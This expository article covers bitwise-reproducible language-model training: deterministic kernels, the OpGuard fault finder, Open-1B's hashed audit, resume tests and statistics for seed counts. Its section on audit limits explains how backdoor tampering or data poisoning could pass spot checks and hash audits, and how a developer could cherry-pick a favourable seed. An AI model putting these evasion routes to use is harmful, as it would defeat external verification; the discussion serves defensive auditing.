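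Attention's backward pass is only part of a training step, so slowing it down lengthens the whole step by a smaller percentage. As a rough guide, if the attention backward pass takes 20% of a step, losing 37.9% of its throughput makes the step about 12% longer. For whole layers of three language models, counting both the forward and backward passes, DASH was 2% to 10% faster than the old deterministic mode, but that comparison doesn't measure how much slower deterministic training is than ordinary training.

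Some developers give up the fast kernel instead. vLLM's instructions for vime, its reinforcement learning framework, include uninstalling FlashAttention 3 before a deterministic run. The slowdown can be much larger in reinforcement learning if the trainer and the inference engine must also add numbers in the same order. Zhu and colleagues found that this can reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

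### Repeatable runs despite interruptions

According to Zhou and colleagues, Google made pretraining deterministic for PaLM, a language model with versions of up to 540 billion parameters, so that resuming from any checkpoint gave bit-identical results. They add that this required tight control of the entire hardware and software stack, which is rare elsewhere.

Stanford CRFM's *Levanter 1.0 Release Announcement* (2023) describes open training software with the same aim. The same code on the same hardware configuration should give exactly the same loss curve, even after several preemptions. A checkpoint contains the model, the optimizer state and the main random generator, from which the program derives all the others. Levanter also logs the code version, the settings and the installed packages. As evidence, the announcement plots overlapping loss curves from a run that resumed several times,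 but a plot can't show whether the last bits match.

Bitwise repeatability is mainly useful for debugging. If the loss jumps, engineers can return to a checkpoint from before the jump, change one thing and rerun the same steps. Without repeatability, they couldn't tell whether the change had fixed the problem or the jump had just not happened this time.

Levanter's current documentation is more cautious. It limits the guarantee to TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning, and warns that resuming on a different number of machines breaks reproducibility. This restriction matters for runs on preemptible machines. Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* describes how the Marin project trains open models with Levanter on preemptible TPUs and adds or removes groups of them during a run. Marin aims for reproducible results even when training stops and restarts, but going by Levanter's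 documentation, it can achieve this only if the restarted run has the same number of machines.

### Locating the first wrong bit

OpGuard, Zhou and colleagues' system, uses repeatability to find faults. It compares a suspect run with a reference run that should compute the same thing, perhaps using an older software version or another training framework.

OpGuard first removes harmless causes of differences between runs by fixing the seeds, the data order, the choice of library kernels and the order of sums across GPUs. If the runs start from a checkpoint, it also restores the complete training state. Zhou and colleagues treat any remaining variation as a sign of a fault. In their view, a custom kernel whose result depends on timing has a bug, even if its author accepted the variation for speed.

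A short trial run then identifies operations that both programs share, such as a linear layer or an attention block. The programs may use different kernels for these operations, but the arrays of numbers passed between operations should be identical. During the real run, OpGuard computes a fingerprint of each operation's inputs and outputs using XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Changing a single bit in an array changes its fingerprint. Unlike a floating-point sum, the fingerprint doesn't depend on the order in which the GPU combines the numbers.

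OpGuard then matches the two logs, allowing for operations that ran in a slightly different order or that appear in only one log. It reports the first matched operation whose fingerprints differ. If that operation's inputs were the same in both runs but its outputs were not, the fault is in that operation. Later differences may simply result from it.

Engineers at ByteDance used OpGuard on 20 faults that they could not resolve by simpler means. The table shows five of the 11 faults for which they had reliable records.

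| Symptom | Cause | Manual search | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss changed after about 3,080 steps | Timing error in an embedding kernel | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Arrays had mismatched shapes | One wrong bit sent a token to the wrong group of experts | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| Run diverged after a resume | The program overwrote the optimizer's step variable | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Backward kernel varied between runs | Nobody had turned on the deterministic setting | 3 days | 5 minutes |
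| Tokens gradually went to different experts | Error in counting tokens per expert | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

The time savings are probably overstated. The manual times run from when a ticket was opened to when the cause was found. The OpGuard times are engineers' estimates of how long they spent reviewing and confirming its results, so they apparently exclude the time for rerunning the job. Also, in a few of the 20 cases, such as the missing setting, the computation was correct and only the rounding varied.

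When the embedding fault reappeared in a later run, at around step 1,535, an early version of OpGuard flagged the next operation that read the damaged table. That version didn't yet monitor the backward kernel, but one more test confirmed the cause. The faulty kernel had been in PyTorch for seven years.

To test how much an exact comparison helps, Zhou and colleagues turned off the determinism controls and ignored differences below a tolerance. They located the exact operation in 10 of the 20 cases with a tolerance of 0.00001, and in only 7 with 0.001. When a tracer forced the GPU to synchronize after each operation, four of the faults disappeared because they depended on the timing that the tracer had changed.

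Hardware can also compute wrong results without any sign of failure, a problem called silent data corruption (Ma, Pei and colleagues, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025). OpGuard found 21 machines with this problem, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks. ByteDance's study of such faults, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), draws on 35 million GPU hours of training.

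OpGuard's overhead depends on how much it monitors. Checking only some of the communication between GPUs, which is enough to spot a faulty machine, adds at most about 1% to the running time. The usual debugging mode adds 25% to 45%, and monitoring every operation adds roughly 80% to 95%. Saving the complete arrays instead of fingerprints would make training about 3,000 times slower. Deterministic kernels can add further overhead.

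Engineers often save money by trying to reproduce a fault on fewer machines, but failing to reproduce it there proves little. In one case, a fault on 1,024 machines did not recur on 512 because the smaller group didn't include the broken machine.

### The same bits on different hardware

Fixing the order of addition on one type of GPU doesn't make its results match those from another type. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps, a library from their company, Gensyn, that gives identical bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. RepOps computes every sum in the same order on all of them, but the order of addition is only one of several differences between them.

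Many chips can compute a × b + c in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which rounds once, while separate multiply and add instructions round twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. With separate instructions, the computer rounds it to 5.61 and gets 0.01. With the fused instruction, it subtracts before rounding and gets 0.0088. Compilers choose between the two differently on different chips, so RepOps always uses separate instructions.

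Chips also differ in how they handle subnormals, which are numbers so close to zero (below about 10⁻³⁸ in fp32) that the format can store them only with reduced precision. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs and CPUs normally keep them. RepOps replaces them with zero on every chip so that results match those from chips that can't keep them.

Dividing by 6 can give different results on a CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. The CPU carries out the division, while the GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, so the last bit can differ. This can happen with any divisor that isn't a power of two. RepOps avoids the difference by always multiplying by the same stored value.

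RepOps uses a counter-based random number generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. Each number is therefore the same on every chip, regardless of how many threads compute the numbers or in what order. An ordinary generator produces each number from its previous internal state, and on a GPU the result can depend on how many threads share the work. Open-1B uses the counter-based generator for its starting weights. It has no dropout, so training needs few other random choices besides the data order, which its loader fixes separately.

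Gradients also need a fixed order across the cluster. Open-1B trained on six servers with eight GPUs each. Within a server, the GPUs exchange their gradients without adding anything, and each then sums the numbers for its own share of the parameters in ascending order of GPU. Across servers, the order is

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6)

This method sends more data than NVIDIA's usual ring. In a separate test on six servers, it took 2.8 seconds, while NVIDIA's library took 0.8 seconds. With two servers, it took only 13% longer.

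### How outsiders check a step

At every training step, the program published a hash of the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state on each GPU. Donaghy and colleagues also released a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can load the state before a step and redo the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single machine. The audit program adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster, applies the optimizer, and compares the resulting hash with the published one. To check a step between checkpoints, an auditor presumably also has to replay the steps since the previous checkpoint.

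The hashes were also useful during training. Open-1B ran in seven segments because of engineering problems. After each restart, the run repeated some steps from the previous segment, and the researchers could check that the hashes matched.

A full audit takes about as much computation as the training itself. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and roughly 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. They therefore propose that many auditors each check some of the 80,957 steps.

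Random spot checks can miss tampering that affects only a few steps. Auditors who checked 1,000 steps at random would have a 1.2% chance of finding a single altered step, and a 71% chance of finding at least one if 100 had been altered. A backdoor may need only a few training examples, so auditors would have to check nearly every step to rule one out.

### The price of Open-1B

The table shows how many tokens per second the same model architecture processed in training.

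| Version | One server | Six servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, bf16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, bf16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility slows training by about a factor of five. That figure compares 8-bit reproducible training without hashes to 16-bit PyTorch, both on six servers. When both versions used bf16, PyTorch was 8.8 times as fast on six servers and 12.2 times as fast on one. PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast as the setup used for the released run, which was 8-bit with hashes.

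Better software could reduce this overhead. Computing the hashes took about six seconds per step, mainly because the program first moved the data from the GPU to the CPU, and the researchers plan to compute them on the GPU instead. However, the slow network between their servers held back PyTorch more than the reproducible version, so the gap on six servers could be wider on a faster network.

Open-1B trained for 27.8 days on 400 billion tokens. At PyTorch's speed, the same machines could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens in that time. The comparable OLMo 2 1B was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and averaged 31.9 on a set of benchmarks, while Open-1B averaged 25.4. Training on fewer tokens probably explains much of the difference, but the two models also had different data and designs.

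The researchers trained in 8-bit precision because reproducible bf16 was about 1.6 times slower. By the end, the model's loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a bf16 version trained in PyTorch, and was most likely higher. They also decided against rounding numbers up or down at random, a standard remedy for unstable low-precision training, because they would have had to build their counter-based generator into the optimizer.

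### Checks that allow for rounding

An auditor could instead repeat part of a run on ordinary software and accept a small difference, but it is hard to choose the limit. When Chang and colleagues repeated safety training with the same seed, the two models' weights ended 6.4 apart. An auditor repeating that run would have to accept a difference of at least 6.4, so tampering that moved the weights less could pass. Checking short stretches allows a tighter limit because rounding differences have less time to grow, but tampering below that limit could still pass.

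Donaghy and colleagues make a similar objection to two earlier methods, proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues, 2021) and proof-of-training-data (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2024), which they call heuristic. They argue that such methods can only make it probable that a developer trained a model as described. That may be enough for many purposes, and it doesn't require the developer to replace every kernel.

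Another approach is to record the rounding. Suppose one GPU computes a sum as 257.0001 and another as 256.9999. Rounded to bf16, the first becomes 258 and the second 256. If the developer records which way the program rounded such borderline numbers, an auditor with a different GPU can round them the same way and get the same result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) takes this approach. The records need storage, but the two GPUs don't have to add in the same order.

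### What an audit can't show

If auditors confirm every step, they have shown that the published data and code produced the published weights, so the developer could not have secretly added training examples. This helps support safety claims, because a hidden backdoor can be very hard to find by testing the finished model.

An audit doesn't show that the data is good. Donaghy and colleagues argue that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present, but this is true only in the sense that all the data is open to inspection. If one of the dataset's 332 million documents contained text designed to plant a backdoor, every hash would still match. Even someone who had read every document couldn't reliably predict how the model would respond to a new jailbreak, so its behaviour would still need to be tested.

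Bitwise repeatability doesn't show that the calculation is correct. In an earlier attempt at training Open-1B, an error in the 8-bit attention kernel set the query gradients to zero. The researchers noticed the problem because the overall size of the gradients slowly increased. An audit using the same kernel would have reproduced the error exactly. RepOps is proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to check it for such errors.

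An audit also covers only the run that the developer chose to publish. A developer could train a model with 20 seeds, test how often each version refuses harmful requests, and release the one with the most convenient result. Every step of the released run would pass the audit, and the other 19 runs would not appear in the published record.

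## What would a reproducible alignment pipeline require?

A pipeline needs bitwise-identical results for some purposes and several independent runs for others, and neither can replace the other.

### Matching the standard to the purpose

| Purpose | Does it need identical bits? | Does it need several independent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Yes, on one type of machine | No |
| Letting an outsider audit the training | Yes, on the auditor's hardware, or a record of the rounding | No |
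| Comparing two training methods | No | Yes, for each method |
| Supporting a safety claim about one released model | Only between the tested weights and the released ones | No, unless the claim also covers future runs |

For debugging, checking that results match within a tolerance is a poor substitute for checking that they are bitwise identical. Zhou and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.0001 may be acceptable in a model's output scores but indicate a serious bug in a loss or a normalization constant. Teams don't need to keep determinism on all the time, though. AMD recommends its deterministic mode for debugging and validation, and advises users to turn it off once they have reproduced or diagnosed a result.

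Instead of requiring identical bits, an audit can use the record of rounding that Srivastava and colleagues proposed. They developed it for clients who pay a service to train a model and want to check its work.

A safety claim about one released model covers a single set of weights, so repeating the training doesn't support it. The developer has to test the same weights that users get, in the same number format. If none of 3,000 test answers are harmful, the true rate is probably below 0.1% for requests like those in the test. The claim no longer applies once the developer retrains the model. A broader claim, that a recipe reliably produces models that refuse harmful requests, requires several runs that start at the earliest stage the claim covers. Repeating only the fine-tuning leaves out the large differences that Chang and colleagues found between pretraining runs.

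### What to record

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends keeping a manifest, a small file that lists what produced the model, with every checkpoint. Verma ties each entry to a failure it would have prevented. The table applies the same idea to a whole alignment pipeline.

| Entry | What to record | What it guards against |
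|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Repository, revision and a hash of the weights | Starting from another branch or a later upload |
| Data | Hashes of the files, the tokenizer and the chat template | Changed examples, or the same text cut into different tokens |
| Data order | Seed, shuffling code, mixture of sources, and the example numbers in each batch | A new order, and skipped or repeated examples |
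| Code and container | Code version, container image, drivers and all settings, including defaults | A kernel or default that changes with an upgrade |
| Hardware and layout | GPU model and number, parallel layout, micro-batch size | Sums grouped in another order |
| Seeds | The seed of every generator in every process | Random draws that the main seed doesn't control |
| Stops and resumes | Step, cause, checkpoint used, and anything that changed afterwards | Lost training state and unrecorded changes to the recipe |
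| Rollouts and rewards | Tokens, their probabilities, the weights and engine that produced them, reward-model hash, scores | Training on different text, or with a different reward |
| Evaluation | Prompts, sampling settings, judge version, raw answers | A changed test that looks like a changed model |
| Other runs | Every run of the recipe, and how the team chose the released one | Mistaking a lucky seed for a good recipe |

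A repository name isn't enough to identify the starting checkpoint, as Chang and colleagues discovered when they started from the wrong one. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the hash of each model snapshot because its models came from the default branches of their repositories, which can change.

The chat template, which marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, needs its own hash. Verma hashes the text the template produces, because training and evaluation code can format the same conversation differently. The manifest should also record what the program did, which may differ from what the team planned. One of Verma's experiments was labeled NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, but used NF4, another 4-bit format, because the GPU couldn't run NVFP4.

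Publishing a seed for the data order helps only if the code still produces the same order from it. Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026), in *SwaFlow*, released language models that learn to recover text from random noise, with a tool that lists the documents used in any training step. One check re-tokenizes the source documents and compares the result with the tokens the loader delivered. Using only the released material, they traced 170 sequences from eight points in training to documents that produced exactly the same tokens.

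The pretraining of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model shows why a log of stops has to include changed settings. The team reduced the batch size from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 at step 18,500, because the run now had three groups of processors and 8,192 isn't divisible by three. At step 21,010, after another move, the team went back to 8,192. Anyone who repeated the run using only its initial settings would train the model on different batches starting at step 18,500.

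Saved rollouts can take up much less space than a checkpoint. A run of 500 steps with 512 answers per step and 5,000 tokens per answer produces 1.28 billion tokens. Storing each token and its probability at four bytes apiece takes about 10 gigabytes, compared with 84 for one full checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model. With saved rollouts, a team can replay the updates without generating the text again. Regenerating the text also requires a reproducible inference engine. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams published instructions for their run with matching training and inference engines.

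Saving the model's raw answers matters because an evaluation, like a training run, may not give the same result twice, even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines showed. A team can run a new judge on the saved answers to see whether the model or the judge changed.

The last entry in the table covers selection. If runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 20 will score 5.6 points above the mean on average. The chosen model may really be safer than the others, but its score is weak evidence of what the recipe usually produces.

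### A test for resuming

A complete record doesn't prove that the software restores everything. Amazon's Plumbline checks, for example, found runs that had resumed incorrectly even though their loss kept falling normally. A short test can catch many such faults before a long run.

Run A trains for 200 steps without stopping. Run B trains for 100 steps, saves a checkpoint and stops. A new process then loads the checkpoint and trains for another 100. Both runs need the learning-rate schedule of the full-length job. If engineers launch the first half of B as a 100-step job, its learning rate may fall to zero by step 100, and the runs will differ for a reason unrelated to resuming. Run B should stop mid-epoch so that the test also checks whether the data position is restored.

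In deterministic mode, engineers should first run A twice. If the two copies differ, the mode isn't deterministic and they have to fix that first. Otherwise they can compare hashes of A and B at step 100 and after every later step. The hashes should cover the weights, optimizer state, learning rate, random generators and the next batch. The first mismatch narrows down the cause:

- If the states already differ at step 100, before B resumes training, the fault is in saving or loading.
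- If the states match but the loss at step 101 differs, the hashes have missed something that affects the forward pass, such as a dropout setting.
- If that loss matches but the weights after step 101 differ, the cause is in the backward pass or the optimizer.

Without deterministic mode, even a correct resume won't match exactly, so the engineers need to know how much identical runs differ. They could use the same seed for four uninterrupted runs and four resumed ones, then compare a measure they chose in advance, such as the average loss over the last 50 steps. If resuming makes no difference, there is only a 2 in 70 chance that the four resumed runs all score higher, or all score lower, than every uninterrupted run. The test takes 1,600 steps, about an eighth of the supervised stage that Chang and colleagues ran.

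A resume test that stops at step 100 can miss lost Adam state if it checks only the first update. Suppose β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.999 and the gradient is constant. If the program loses only the step count, the first update after the resume is 1.02 times its normal size. If it loses only the averages, the update is 0.98 times its normal size. In both cases, two errors happen to nearly cancel at this point in training. By the twelfth update, the sizes are 0.47 and 2.1 times normal, respectively. A comparison with a tolerance must therefore cover many steps after the resume, and engineers should repeat it from a checkpoint late in a real run, where the errors are larger.

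A job that may resume on a different number of GPUs needs a separate test for that case. The results will usually not be bitwise identical, but every step should still use the same examples. For reinforcement learning, one of the test interruptions should happen while the model is generating answers.

### How many runs to compare two methods

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of one method, Δ the smallest gap worth detecting, and n the number of runs per method. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

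n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Sweeney uses this formula for shuffling noise and Verma uses it for reinforcement learning. With a spread of 3 points, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 36 runs per method, while detecting a gap of 6 points takes about 4. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. Verma measured a spread of about 5 points, at which detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method and detecting a 2-point gain takes nearly 100.

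Under the formula, Sweeney's comparison of two data mixes needed about 8 runs per mix at the lowest learning rate, 65 at the middle one and 174 at the highest. Sweeney's 25 runs were enough only at the lowest rate.

As Verma warns, the spread has to be measured across independent training runs, not estimated from the checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of one evaluation.

### Why the formula fails with few runs

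The formula assumes that σ is known, which makes it too optimistic when n is small. A t-test uses an estimate of σ from the runs, so with only four runs per method, the gap must be larger to count as significant. The chance of detecting a gap of 2σ is then about 65% instead of 80%. Six runs per method raise it above 80%.

A bad estimate of σ does more damage. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, calculated what happens when a pilot study of five runs underestimates the spread by 40%, which happens about one time in six. A comparison that needs 17 runs per method then appears to need only 7. The uncertainty is even greater for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs in Greek. The 95% interval for their standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting a 5-point gap could take anywhere from 4 to 482 runs per method.

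Small samples can also produce false discoveries. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running task and found a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.031. A test at the 5% significance level should make this mistake 5% of the time, but in their experiments a bootstrap test, which resamples the measured scores, made it about 10% of the time with small samples. Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods' scores to have different spreads, stayed closer to 5%.

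It is also common to miss a real difference by running too few seeds. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes a test with five seeds per method that found no significant difference from the baselines. A simulation showed that even if the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times as large, the test would have detected this only 33% of the time. The detection rate rose to 69% with 10 seeds and 84% with 15. The actual test with 15 seeds found a clear difference from every baseline.

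Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which few teams can afford for a large model. A cheaper option is to pool the standard deviation estimates from several methods. With three runs of one method, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. With three runs of each of five methods, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the pooled estimate, if all five methods have similar standard deviations.

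Verma suggests reducing the spread itself and reports that training with NF4 had about a third of the standard deviation of training with bf16 (0.029 versus 0.085). A reduction that large would cut one comparison from 56 runs per method to about 7. But each standard deviation comes from four seeds, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### Sharing seeds between methods

A team can give both methods the same set of seeds and compare them pair by pair. If an unusual data order raises the refusal rate of both methods, it cancels out of the difference. Let ρ be the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds. The number of pairs needed is

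n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/Δ)²

If two methods' results on shared seeds have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier example needs 18 runs per method instead of 36, but if the correlation is zero, sharing seeds doesn't reduce the number of runs. The correlation can easily be zero, because two methods soon reach different weights and the same data order may affect them differently. They may not even share an order if one of them uses more data. The correlation therefore has to be measured, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences.

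*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) pairs shared seeds in this way and tests the differences by flipping their signs in every combination. The test doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, but it needs at least six pairs to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Five pairs give 32 combinations, so even if all five differences have the same sign, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six pairs, it can be as low as 0.031. The paper also makes clear that its 200 evaluation questions don't count as 200 training seeds.

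### When only one run is affordable

A team with only one run can still make claims about the model it has. It can also compare that model with a single run of another method if it knows the standard deviation between runs (σ) from other experiments. The difference between two single runs has to exceed 2.77σ to be significant at the 5% level. If σ is 3 points, the threshold is 8.3 points, so a 5-point improvement would not be significant.

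Verma accepts single runs for quantities that vary little, such as training speed, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable. Chang and colleagues repeated only the last stage, DPO, which takes the least compute. Their estimate of the spread in results across runs leaves out variation from earlier stages, so the true spread is probably larger.

Another option is to build a randomized experiment into the training run. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied how much a single exposure to a document changes a model. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. Compared with a model trained on none of these documents, their model raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of its partner in 85.4% of the main group of pairs.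 A team could test refusal examples the same way, by training on a random half of them and testing on requests matched to both halves.

This design has two limits. First, training on some documents also affects how the model handles similar ones. For scientific papers, the average gain on papers the model had never seen was larger than the extra gain on those inserted into training, so the effect on refusals might show up equally in both halves. Second, comparing thousands of document pairs in one run does not directly measure how the effect would vary between runs.

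### Is a repeatable run still only one draw?

The main objection to investing in determinism is that fixing the seed makes one random draw repeatable but doesn't show how typical that draw is. Sweeney makes this point about shuffling.

If two deterministic runs are identical except for one change, that change must have caused any difference between them. This makes determinism very useful for finding faults and for studying a few training steps, but it is less useful for studying a model's final behaviour. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing one bit of one weight altered the final predictions almost as much as a new seed. So if a new learning rate lowers the refusal rate in a deterministic pair of runs, it did cause the drop for that seed, but a trivial change might have caused a similar drop. Researchers can check this by adding runs with trivial changes, so they still need several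 runs.

Banaei and colleagues' results show that a shared seed can add little when estimating average effects. They compared their model with two released runs, one with the same seed and one with a different seed. The estimated effect of inserting a document was the same in both comparisons, to the precision they report. To detect the effect in a collection of documents, they needed 13 matched pairs with the same seed and 14 with the different seed. However, their same-seed comparison wasn't bit-exact, and they couldn't separate hardware nondeterminism from the effects of the inserted documents.

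### What developers publish now

Ai2's open OLMo releases have already allowed outsiders to repeat official training stages. Banaei and colleagues reran the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, which has 23,852 updates, from the released checkpoint and optimizer state. They reconstructed the official data order from its seed and checked samples of it before training and before each resumption. Ai2 had also released runs of this stage with three different seeds, so the team could compare seeds without doing more runs.

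For post-training, Ai2 publishes the data and separate checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues reused its SFT examples, preference pairs and seeds. They note that Ai2 built the preference pairs for its own SFT model, partly from that model's answers, so someone who repeats SFT with a new seed and then uses the published pairs is training on another model's answers. Measuring the variation of the whole recipe would require generating new pairs for each run.

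Marin publishes more of the process. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), Marin's system logs the settings, code versions, datasets and metrics of every experiment. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to public discussions, training logs and, in many cases, conclusions. This helps with unreported runs, although the list includes only selected experiments.

Marin's reproducibility claims are harder to assess. Google reports that the 8-billion-parameter model stayed bit-for-bit reproducible across preemptions while moving between different types of hardware. That is hard to reconcile with Stanford CRFM's warning about changing the number of machines, unless Google's report covers only restarts on an unchanged set of machines. Published hashes, like those of Open-1B, would let outsiders check the claim.

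Oba and colleagues released 386 training states with the optimizer state and data position, but without the state of the random number generators. A run resumed from one of them gets the same text but different random noise, which these models also train on. They disclose this and say they don't expect bit-identical results on other hardware, so users know which standard the release meets.

Laboratories that keep their weights private usually publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card can support claims about the released model, but without the checkpoints, data and code, outsiders can't repeat the training or measure how much another run would differ.

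A laboratory could provide some of this information without releasing the model. It could publish a hash of the tested weights and confirm that users get those same weights. It could also report how many times it ran each stage of post-training, how it chose the final run, and how much refusal rates varied between runs.
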